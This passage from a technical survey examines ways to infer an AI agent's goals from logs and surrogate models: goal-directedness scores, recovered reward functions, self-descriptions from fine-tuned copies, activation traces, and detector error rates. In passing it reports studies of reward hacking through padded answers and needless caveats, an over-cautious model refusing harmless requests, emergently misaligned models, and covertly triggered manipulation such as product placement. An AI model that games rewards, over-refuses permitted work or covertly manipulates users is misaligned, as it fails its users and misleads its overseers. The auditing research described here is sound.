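When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. If these functions could reward the agent's actions directly, every deterministic policy would reach the maximum score, much as the log-policy reward fits every policy, so they use functions that depend only on states. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model for goals defined on the text it outputs would reveal little.

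They tested MEG in CliffWorld, a windy grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one side. Measured against the true reward, the optimal policy for reaching a single goal square had a MEG score of 37.8. When the goal region covered four squares, the optimal policy scored only 18.9, because more policies do well on an easier task. When the utility function was treated as unknown and had to be searched for, the scores were about the same in both cases, at 34.3 and 35.4. The policy for the larger region still headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained it better. The search should have reached at least 37.8 in the first case, but it fell short because such a search gives only a lower limit.

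A utility function can easily predict behaviour better than random choice does. Suppose a system circles clockwise around a block of four squares. A utility function that rewards those squares rules out two of the four moves at each step, so it scores about 0.69 per step, half the maximum. The system would seem fairly goal-directed, although the rule "always turn right" explains its behaviour completely. When Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device explanations, the device explanation won easily for a system running in circles.

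### Learning the difference from sampled policies

Both of these methods require the observer to solve the environment for each candidate goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train a classifier instead:

1. They sample policies from three sources. For uniform policies, they pick an action at random in every state. For random-reward policies, they give every transition a random reward between −1 and 1 and find an optimal policy. For sparse-reward policies, they do the same but reward only some transitions.
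2. They choose two of the sources, draw equally from both, and train a classifier to output the probability $p$ that a policy came from the more goal-directed source.
3. They convert $p$ into a score, $G = p/(1-p)$.

The conversion follows from Bayes' rule. For random-reward and uniform policies in equal numbers,

$$p = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward}) + P(\pi \mid \text{uniform})}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{uniform})}.$$

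With ten states and four actions there are about a million deterministic policies, so each has about a one-in-a-million chance under uniform sampling. If $p = 0.9$, the policy is nine times as likely to arise from optimising a random reward as from uniform sampling. Comparing sparse-reward with random-reward policies is a narrower test of whether a simple reward function explains a policy, given that the policy is optimal for some reward function.

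Xu and Rivera first generated 10,000 decision problems of this size, in which actions had deterministic outcomes and every state had an action that stayed there. Optimised policies were best recognised by how rarely they stayed put, and next best by how many other states were directly reachable from the states they visited, which was higher than for other policies. A neural network did no better than logistic regression on these features, and neither could reliably separate sparse-reward from random-reward policies. In problems with random transition probabilities, even optimal policies were hard to distinguish from random ones. Optimising for 10,000 reward functions in one such problem produced a nearly uniform spread of policies.

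The next test used Taxi, a game with 500 states and six actions in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. The researchers trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. But the classifiers put policies trained on the game's own reward firmly in the dense group, although that reward is fairly sparse. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because the taxi can earn the large delivery reward only once, whereas policies trained on random sparse rewards could return to a rewarding state repeatedly.

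In a further check, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the ratings stayed about the same. They then swapped north with south and east with west throughout each policy, and the ratings still didn't change. They concluded that the classifiers were probably detecting how often the taxi stayed where it was. The loops alone wouldn't prove this, since a looping policy could be optimal for a reward function that rewards looping. But if reversing the taxi's directions doesn't change the ratings, the classifiers can't be responding to where it is going.

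For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced sparse and dense rewards with sparse and dense training signals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths problems, computing the loss on every token, on ten random tokens or on one. A classifier trained on the activations of some of these models could also rank models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems by how sparse their training signal was. This shows that the sparsity of the training signal can be recognised from a model's activations, but the experiment doesn't test whether sparse training makes a model pursue goals.

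### Judging an agent by its own map

An agent can also score badly because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text, and trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

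Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map, which suggests that many failures came from a poor map and not from the lack of a goal. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid. The figure was 88.4% in the most open grids for which it could be calculated and 37.4% in mazes, where a chance match is less likely. Changing the activations at a single layer also didn't change the model's moves, so they don't claim that the model acts on the decoded map.

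In one behavioural test that needed no probe, Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in a grid with no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards it. They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. A single score for how well the model pursued its assigned goal would count these detours only as errors, although they are not random.

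### Which tests carry over to a clone

The agents-and-devices test and MEG use only a model of the environment and the agent's actions in the states it visited. They give the same results on a clone as on the original to the extent that the clone is accurate. But an observer can also apply them directly to the logs, because MacDermott and colleagues' formula works with an average over recorded trajectories. Using a clone instead only adds the clone's errors, so if the original mouse always goes to the cheese and its clone misses 1% of the time, MEG falls from 0.69 to 0.64.

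The way the observer runs the clone can affect the score far more than such errors. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time and the clone has learned this exactly. If the observer always takes the clone's most probable action, the clone goes to the cheese every time, and its score rises from 0.19 to 0.69. The observer should sample from the clone's probabilities instead. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in the first state, because they then spend their time in different places.

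An observer might need a clone to use Xu and Rivera's policy classifier, because its input is the agent's action in every state and logs rarely cover them all. But a clone that tended to stay put in unfamiliar states would lower the classifier's score, whatever the agent would have done there.

Classifiers that read a clone's activations measure the clone's own training. Behavioural cloning computes a loss on every recorded action, which is a dense signal in Xu and Rivera's sense. Their Llama classifier would therefore probably put a clone in the dense group even if the original agent had learned from a single reward at the end of each task. Arghal and colleagues' method would recover the clone's map, which may differ from the agent's because copying behaviour doesn't reliably preserve internal mechanisms.

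Tests that put pressure on a system have a similar limitation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026. It grades a system partly by whether its goal survives ambiguity and attempts to redirect it. If the logs used to fit a clone contain no such attempts, the clone's resistance to them is not evidence of whether the agent would resist them.

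### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits a particular formal model, not a property of the system itself. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow.

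Different goals can produce the same behaviour, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to name the goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a formal version, in which a trajectory reveals a goal only up to the class of goals that produce the same behaviour. This is less of a problem for deciding whether the agent has any goal. For example, if the cheese is the only yellow thing in the grid, MEG is 0.69 for both "cheese" and "something yellow".

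Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a goal produces the same recognisable pattern inside every network that has it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then used probes to try to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. This supports their view that different weights can implement the same goal, but it doesn't show that the networks contain no information about their task. Running them on data from the two tasks might easily have revealed which task each had learned.

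Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Before judging whether something is an agent, an observer must decide where the system ends and its environment begins, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Abel and colleagues call these decisions a reference frame and regard them as arbitrary.

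Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They propose a necessary condition based on mechanism, which is that a system's own activity must change the rules by which it transforms its inputs. A thermostat fails this condition, and so would a clone that maps each state to an action by a fixed rule, even if the agent it copied had been learning. An observer therefore can't use such a clone to check whether the agent meets the condition.

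According to Dennett's intentional stance, we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we need to explain a system's behaviour this way, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. Rajcic and Søgaard object that several interpretations can predict equally well in their own contexts, so accepting Dennett's view means giving up on objective measurement.

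The two sides are closer than they seem. The observer chooses the frame, which consists of the candidate goals, the rival devices and the variables, but once these are fixed, how well each explanation predicts new behaviour is a matter of fact. Two observers who disagree about the frame can therefore compare their predictions. The comparison can't settle whether a system really has a goal whenever attributing one to it predicts its behaviour well. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists defining goals precisely enough to measure them as work to be done.

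The frame also matters in practice to anyone who works from logs. Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, and the mouse always finds it, but the log records only which way the mouse turned. The turns look random, and the mouse's MEG falls from 0.69 to zero. A clone trained on this log would also turn at random, so testing it in a grid with cheese would wrongly suggest that the mouse wasn't pursuing the cheese.

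## Surrogates built from a language model's outputs

A language model's log usually consists of prompts and answers. An observer can use this log to fit a reward model that scores each answer, or to fine-tune another language model and then question that copy. Most of these methods compare two models, usually the one under study and a baseline, which is the same model before the training that produced the behaviour of interest.

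### Rewards from a comparison with the baseline

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the language model to give answers that score highly. A penalty keeps it close to the baseline $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$ with possible answers $y$, training tries to maximise

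$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,R(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In earlier formulas a larger $\beta$ meant less randomness, but here it means a stronger pull towards the baseline. If we write $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, the same objective becomes

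$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is another KL divergence, so the best policy is the one that makes it zero:

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

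The reward is therefore the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, multiplied by an unknown scale $\beta$, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to train language models on human preferences without a separate reward model. The constant cancels because each comparison uses two answers to the same prompt.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

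| Answer | Baseline probability | Probability after training | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 |

After training, A and B are equally likely, but B has the higher reward because training made A less likely and didn't change B's probability. The reward gap between C and B is twice the gap between B and A. The observer can't tell how large either gap is without knowing $\beta$. The observer also can't tell whether C is better than an answer to some other prompt.

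The formula assumes that training found the best policy, which real training only approximates. Like the log-policy reward, it fits any behaviour, even that of a model trained only to imitate examples, without any reward. A habit that the baseline already had and that training didn't affect has a log-ratio of zero, however strong the habit is. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the convention of replacing the baseline's probabilities with 1 when the baseline is unavailable, which turns the log-ratio into the log-policy reward.

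### Fitting a separate reward network

An observer who could read off both models' probabilities could calculate the log-ratio directly. The method that Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose in *IR³* needs only answers from the two models. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline. They then train a network to give each answer a score $s_i$ and to pick out the trained model's answer with probability

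$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The scores recover the log-ratio because the probability that answer $i$ came from the trained model is proportional to $\pi_E(y_i \mid x)$ times the baseline probabilities of the other four answers. Dividing by the product of all five baseline probabilities leaves $\pi_E(y_i \mid x)/\pi_0(y_i \mid x)$, so the ideal score is the logarithm of this ratio plus any constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the only candidates were C from the trained model and A from the baseline, the ratios would be 4 and 0.5, and an ideal network would assign C a probability of 0.89.

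To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained language models on five known reward models, with Llama-2-7B as the baseline. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and averaged 0.86; the abstract reports the highest figure. The two rewards ranked two answers the same way 84% to 88% of the time. These results used 50,000 pairs of answers. With 5,000 pairs, the 0.89 correlation fell to 0.79.

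Beigi and colleagues also trained the baseline again, using the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the original trained model in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. In a comparison of methods, a model that only imitated the trained model's answers won 38.5% of the time. Direct preference optimisation, with the trained model's answers marked as the better ones, did best at 49.6%. Anyone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour therefore doesn't need a separate reward network, though having one gives researchers scores they can break down.

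They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward network's score is a weighted sum of its last layer of activations, so each feature makes its own contribution to the score. Beigi and colleagues look for features behind reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward, for example by padding its answers. They take known examples of hacking and calculate for each feature

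$$H_i = \frac{\text{average contribution in hacked answers} - \text{usual average}}{\text{usual standard deviation}}.$$

The method flags a feature if it raises the score of hacked answers on average and $H_i$ is greater than 2. In a case where training had favoured length, it flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: needless elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

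The abstract reports that the method identifies hacking features with over 90% precision, but the detailed results for hacked answers are more modest. The area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, was between 0.78 and 0.84. The flagged features ranked a hacked answer above a clean one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for simple heuristics such as length.

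A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the features matter. Beigi and colleagues retrained an over-cautious model with a penalty on the flagged features. It then refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about as many harmful ones as before.

The method requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault it is meant to detect. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against faults nobody has anticipated. An observer who doesn't know what an agent is trying to do may have no examples. The examples also need to be varied, because $H_i$ compares hacked answers with answers in general. If all the hacked examples came from medical questions, the method might flag features for medical language.

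### Several rewards for one model

In earlier work, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) show how much the choice of reward model can vary. They used two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that had been trained with RLHF to avoid toxic language. For each, they fitted a reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the baseline by as wide a margin as possible. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

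These figures don't show that the method found the training reward. The researchers chose the pairs according to toxicity, so the data already separated toxic from non-toxic text before the method was applied. The recovered rewards classified sentences slightly better than the reward model used in training, so the figures must measure how well a reward detects toxicity, not how closely it matches the original. The trained model's outputs still mattered, because accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50% when its RLHF training had gone badly.

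Joselowitz and colleagues then retrained the baselines on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, similar to the 6.7% after the original training. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%. The original training had lowered it only to 22.2%, so matching that result is weak evidence that the recovered reward was right.

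Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward model after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these models classified text about equally well, but some gave toxic text large penalties while others gave clean text large rewards. Part of this difference may be meaningless, because adding 10 to scores of −10 and 0 turns them into 0 and 10. The researchers see the variety as a strength because it gives practitioners a range of plausible preferences to choose from, but it is less helpful to an observer who wants to know which preferences the agent has.

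### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep track of all the rewards that fit, instead of choosing one. They describe each text $o$ by a list of numbers $\phi(o)$, which are averages of a language model's activations, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R_\theta(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o)$. Each piece of evidence is a pair of continuations of the same prompt, $o^+$ from the trained model and $o^-$ from the baseline. They treat the pair as if the agent had preferred $o^+$, with probability

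$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. They start with a wide normal distribution for every weight in $\theta$ and use Bayes' rule to narrow it over five rounds of data. The distribution after each round, the posterior, is the starting point for the next.

The method recovered rewards from models trained to avoid toxicity and, in a second test, from models trained to be helpful. The accuracy in the table is the share of pairs in which the trained model's text received the higher recovered reward. The AUROC is the probability that a good text receives a higher reward than a bad one when the two are scored separately.

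| Training aim | Model | Accuracy on pairs | AUROC for single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Less toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 0.70 |

Ranking texts from different prompts should be impossible if each prompt has its own unknown constant. Bou and colleagues can rank them because they assume the reward depends only on the continuation. This assumption is plausible for toxicity but less so for helpfulness, since an answer that helps with one question may be useless for another.

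Labelling the trained model's text as preferred creates a different problem. Even on high-risk prompts, the baselines produced toxic text only about 12% to 26% of the time, so in many pairs neither text would have been toxic. For those pairs, the reward has to be fitted to some other difference between the two models' writing. If training made a model's sentences shorter, the recovered reward would favour short sentences, although nobody had rewarded them.

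Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts to test whether the method can flag outputs for which its reward estimates are unreliable. The variance of the reward under the posterior separated the affected outputs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, while an ordinary toxicity classifier did little better than chance, at 0.55 to 0.58. However, the variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training texts, so the test shows that the method detects unfamiliar text. It would probably miss a misleading cue that was common in the training pairs, because the variance would be low for texts containing that cue.

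The last check was to train the baseline on the average reward from each round. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and became less toxic at about the same rate as a model trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that more data made the reward safer to optimise, but weaker evidence that the method found the agent's own reward, since the experiments of Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that quite different rewards can reduce toxicity.

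### Does a narrower posterior mean less ambiguity?

Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. They conclude that the procedure reduces non-identifiability, which is true only for those chosen features on which the paired outputs differ.

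The fall of 701 in the log-determinant reflects a modest change per weight. Llama-3.2-1B represents a text with 2,048 features, and the log-determinant is the sum of the log-variances of their weights, so the typical weight's standard deviation fell by about 16%. Accuracy on pairs barely changed, from 76.0% after one round to 75.2% after five, although the AUROC for single texts rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

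Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If the single-round fit used all the pairs, the gap in the log-determinant must come from the approximation or from the extra optimisation steps in five rounds. If it used fewer pairs, the gap may come from the smaller amount of data.

We can see what makes the posterior narrower from a standard approximation to its inverse covariance:

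$$\Sigma^{-1} \approx \Sigma_0^{-1} + \alpha^2\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^{\top}.$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance before any data, $\Delta\phi_i = \phi(o_i^+) - \phi(o_i^-)$ is the difference in features for pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the trained model's text is preferred. Each pair adds to the sum or leaves it unchanged, so we should expect narrowing from almost any data.

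The posterior can narrow even when the preferences are random. Suppose one feature differs by 1 in each of 100 pairs, $\alpha$ is 1, and the weight's prior has a standard deviation of 1. If the text with more of the feature is preferred in 90 pairs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.29. If a coin toss decides which text is preferred, it falls further, to about 0.20, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest at $p_i = 0.5$. The posterior is then narrow around zero, which is correct for this feature, but the narrowing doesn't show that the model of the agent is good.

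If a feature is the same in both texts of every pair, $\Delta\phi_i$ is zero in that direction and the feature's weight stays as uncertain as before. Suppose a company has trained its assistant to recommend a certain brand, but none of the prompts brings up shopping. The observer may narrow the standard deviation of the politeness weight from 1 to 0.01, while that of the brand weight stays at 1. The log-determinant of the covariance matrix for these two weights still falls from 0 to −9.2. If no weighted sum of the features can express the agent's actual reward, the posterior will narrow around the wrong reward.

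Bou and colleagues' approximation of the posterior treats the weights as independent, which can hide some of the remaining ambiguity. Suppose politeness and length always increase together by the same amount, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data fix the sum to within 0.1, each weight still has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The best independent approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.10. An observer would then think the agent's interest in politeness was well established, even though the same data would fit an interest in length.

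### Asking a copy about itself

A reward model outputs numbers, but an observer may prefer an explanation in words. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and the models could then describe it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a model trained to make risky choices between lotteries called itself "risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions another model that was trained on insecure code and could state that its own code was insecure. An observer could therefore try fine-tuning a surrogate on an agent's outputs and asking it to describe its objectives.

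In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments. The third involves the behaviour closest to a goal, a game in which the model must get another person to say a particular word, here "ring" or "spring", without saying the word or revealing its aim. The table shows how many of the models' answers about themselves counted as self-aware.

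| Behaviour | Fine-tuning all layers | Minimal change to one layer | One fixed vector added to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

A single fixed vector, added to the activations of a model that had not been fine-tuned, was nearly as effective as fine-tuning. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had proposed that fine-tuning often does little more than add such a vector, which pushes the model towards a general concept. A constant push towards risk would make a model choose the riskier lottery and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The model could give that correct answer without having examined its own choices. The vectors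 were specific to each behaviour. When Bozoukov and colleagues used the vector for risk to produce self-descriptions about insecure code, or vice versa, only 10% to 22% of answers counted as self-aware.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* instead takes the effect of a fixed vector as a sign that models know their own tendencies partly through an introspective mechanism. It also describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could accurately report these weights without seeing their own choices, which a push towards one concept does not easily explain.

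Whichever account of the mechanism is right, the copy's only information about this particular agent comes from the examples it was fine-tuned on. Suppose a shopping assistant always recommends one brand, which is also the cheapest in every recorded conversation. A copy might describe itself as loyal to the brand or as looking for the lowest price. Both descriptions fit the record, so which one the copy gives would depend on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

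Betley and colleagues compared each description with the behaviour they had trained into the model. Their results show that a model can describe the pattern in its examples, but they don't test whether the description would reveal the goal of a different agent that had produced those examples.

### A report about the agent or about the examples

A model's self-descriptions can follow its latest training data more closely than they follow its behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models harmful in many other ways. They then fine-tuned the same models on the correct answers, and repeated the procedure with insecure and secure code. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated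 and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

After the wrong trivia answers, the models' average harmfulness was 0.71 on a 0-to-1 scale, and they rated themselves at 0.62. After the correct answers, their self-rating dropped to 0.14, while their harmfulness dropped only to 0.43. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers to each question. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models, since the largest one's harmfulness fell to 0.18. Still, we would expect this pattern if a model's self-description partly reflected the examples it had seen most recently.

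In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve language models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. On average, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the models themselves gave 0.28. A model's account of itself therefore seems to draw mostly on general ideas about AI systems. A surrogate could likewise give a plausible account of an agent that would fit many other agents equally well.

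Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing their earlier selves. This is close to what an observer wants from a copy, which should describe the agent that produced the record, even though it is a failure of self-knowledge. However, the improvement didn't carry over to other behaviours or to questions at a different level of detail.

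An observer may not need to ask a copy of the agent to describe itself. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own behaviour to read, without fine-tuning, the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records, reached 0.28. Giving the log to a capable model and asking for a summary is therefore a sensible first step, and a copy's self-description is worth obtaining only if it does better. Asking in the third person may also help. On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

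*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides contrary evidence. Models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that both results can be right. A model forms its answer to a prompt while processing that prompt, so it can learn to report the answer, but a tendency across many situations is never present in a single pass through the network. Either way, a copy's ability to predict its own behaviour would not help it describe the agent, because a copy that had drifted from the agent would describe its own new behaviour.

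### Reading the examples from activations

Researchers can also look for the effects of fine-tuning without relying on what the model reports. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) run the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, then average the differences across passages. They translate the average difference into words, or scale it up, add it to the fine-tuned model's activations and read what the model writes. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, this produced words such as "culinary", although the web text was unrelated to baking.

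Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 fine-tuned models, using GPT-5 as an investigator. With the activation differences and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but no activation differences. For models trained on false facts, using a version from before chat training instead of the exact baseline worked about as well.

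The investigator mostly found the common theme of the examples. Removing the difference from the activations made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. In two of the three model families tested, it also made them better at predicting ordinary text. Minder and colleagues therefore suspect overfitting, because a model whose examples all share a subject can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the investigator's average grade fell below the level for identifying the subject. Broad training of the kind that produces chat assistants left little or no trace.

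This limits what an observer can learn about another agent from the method. If the agent's outputs all concern one subject, a copy trained on them will probably show a clear trace of it, but the observer could have found the subject by reading the outputs. A general assistant's logs cover many subjects, so a copy would probably show only a faint trace of anything they have in common. The trace would also indicate only a subject, not what the agent was trying to achieve. A copy with a strong trace of finance might come from an agent trying to make its users rich or from one trying to sell them bad investments.

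One of the 33 models was an exception because its subject couldn't be found by reading the training data. It had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, through subliminal learning, and the activation differences pointed to cats before the investigator asked any questions. To make use of this, an observer would usually have to start the copy from the agent's own base model.

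## How a verdict is tested against the original agent

A detector's verdict describes the surrogate, and applying it to the agent requires further evidence. The easiest checks use only the recorded trajectories, and they can show that a verdict is wrong but provide little evidence that it is right. The strongest checks require access to the agent itself.

### Agreement among surrogates

An observer can train several surrogates on the same log, with different random seeds and architectures, and apply the detector to each. If the verdicts conflict, they depend on the seed or architecture as well as the log, and the observer shouldn't rely on any of them.

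Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, suggest grouping similar reward models from different techniques or datasets. They expect larger groups to be correct more often, because several methods produced a similar result. This is a good argument if the methods make different mistakes, but surrogates fitted to the same log all share its gaps. Their agreement rules out a fluke of training, but not an error caused by those gaps. For example, ten clones of the CoinRun agent could all turn back for a moved coin that the agent would have run past.

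### Agents with known goals

A stronger check is to run the whole procedure on agents whose goals researchers already know. These agents should differ from the ones used to build the detector, for example in architecture, training method or environment. If the procedure fails on them, this shows that the detector learned something peculiar to the agents it was trained on.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, ran a test of this kind on text. They made two small language models produce ten types of covert influence, such as product placement and emotional manipulation, but only when a prompt touched on certain topics. For each type they also prepared a second setting with a different trigger topic. Classifiers trained in one setting had learned the topic instead of the manipulation, so they did very badly in the other, with $F_1$ scores below 0.15 for several types.

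Language models acting as judges needed no training examples, but they depended on prompts that specified what to look for. OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of cases when its prompt described the particular manipulation and 52% when the prompt asked about manipulation in general. Researchers who test a detector on known goals usually give it a list that includes those goals, so their tests resemble the condition with the specific prompt, whereas an unfamiliar agent may have a goal that is not on the list.

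### What a flag means when the goal is rare

Tests on agents with known goals provide a detector's two error rates, but to judge a verdict, an observer also needs to know how common the goal is. If 1% of 10,000 agents have a dangerous goal, a detector that catches 90% of those and falsely flags 5% of the rest will flag 90 agents that have the goal and 495 that don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
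|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with the goal | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Agents without it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All agents | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged agents, about 15%, have the goal. In a test set where half the agents had it, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Srivastav and colleagues report that when GPT-4.1 looked for needlessly cautious answers in a balanced set, 82% of its flags were correct. At the same error rates, only about 19% would be correct if one answer in twenty had the fault.

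The detector is still useful for screening, since a flag raises the probability that an agent has the goal from 1% to 15%, and no flag lowers it to 0.1%. For 90% of flags to be correct, researchers would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, they would have to test about 3,000 agents without the goal and get no false flags.

An easier remedy is to run a second test whose errors are independent of the first one's. If both tests have the same error rates, an agent flagged by both would have the goal with probability 77%. Running the detector on a second surrogate trained on the same log doesn't give independent errors, because whatever caused the detector to err the first time will often cause it to err again.

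### Distance from the true reward

A detector that returns a reward function can be nearly right, so researchers who know the true one need to measure how far off it is. Subtracting one function from the other won't do, because shaping and scaling can make equivalent functions look very different. Gleave and colleagues devised a measure that ignores both, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC):

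1. Choose a distribution of states, a distribution of actions, and a coverage distribution, which is the set of transitions on which to compare the functions.
2. Put each function into a standard form, with $S$, $A$ and $S'$ drawn independently from the chosen distributions:

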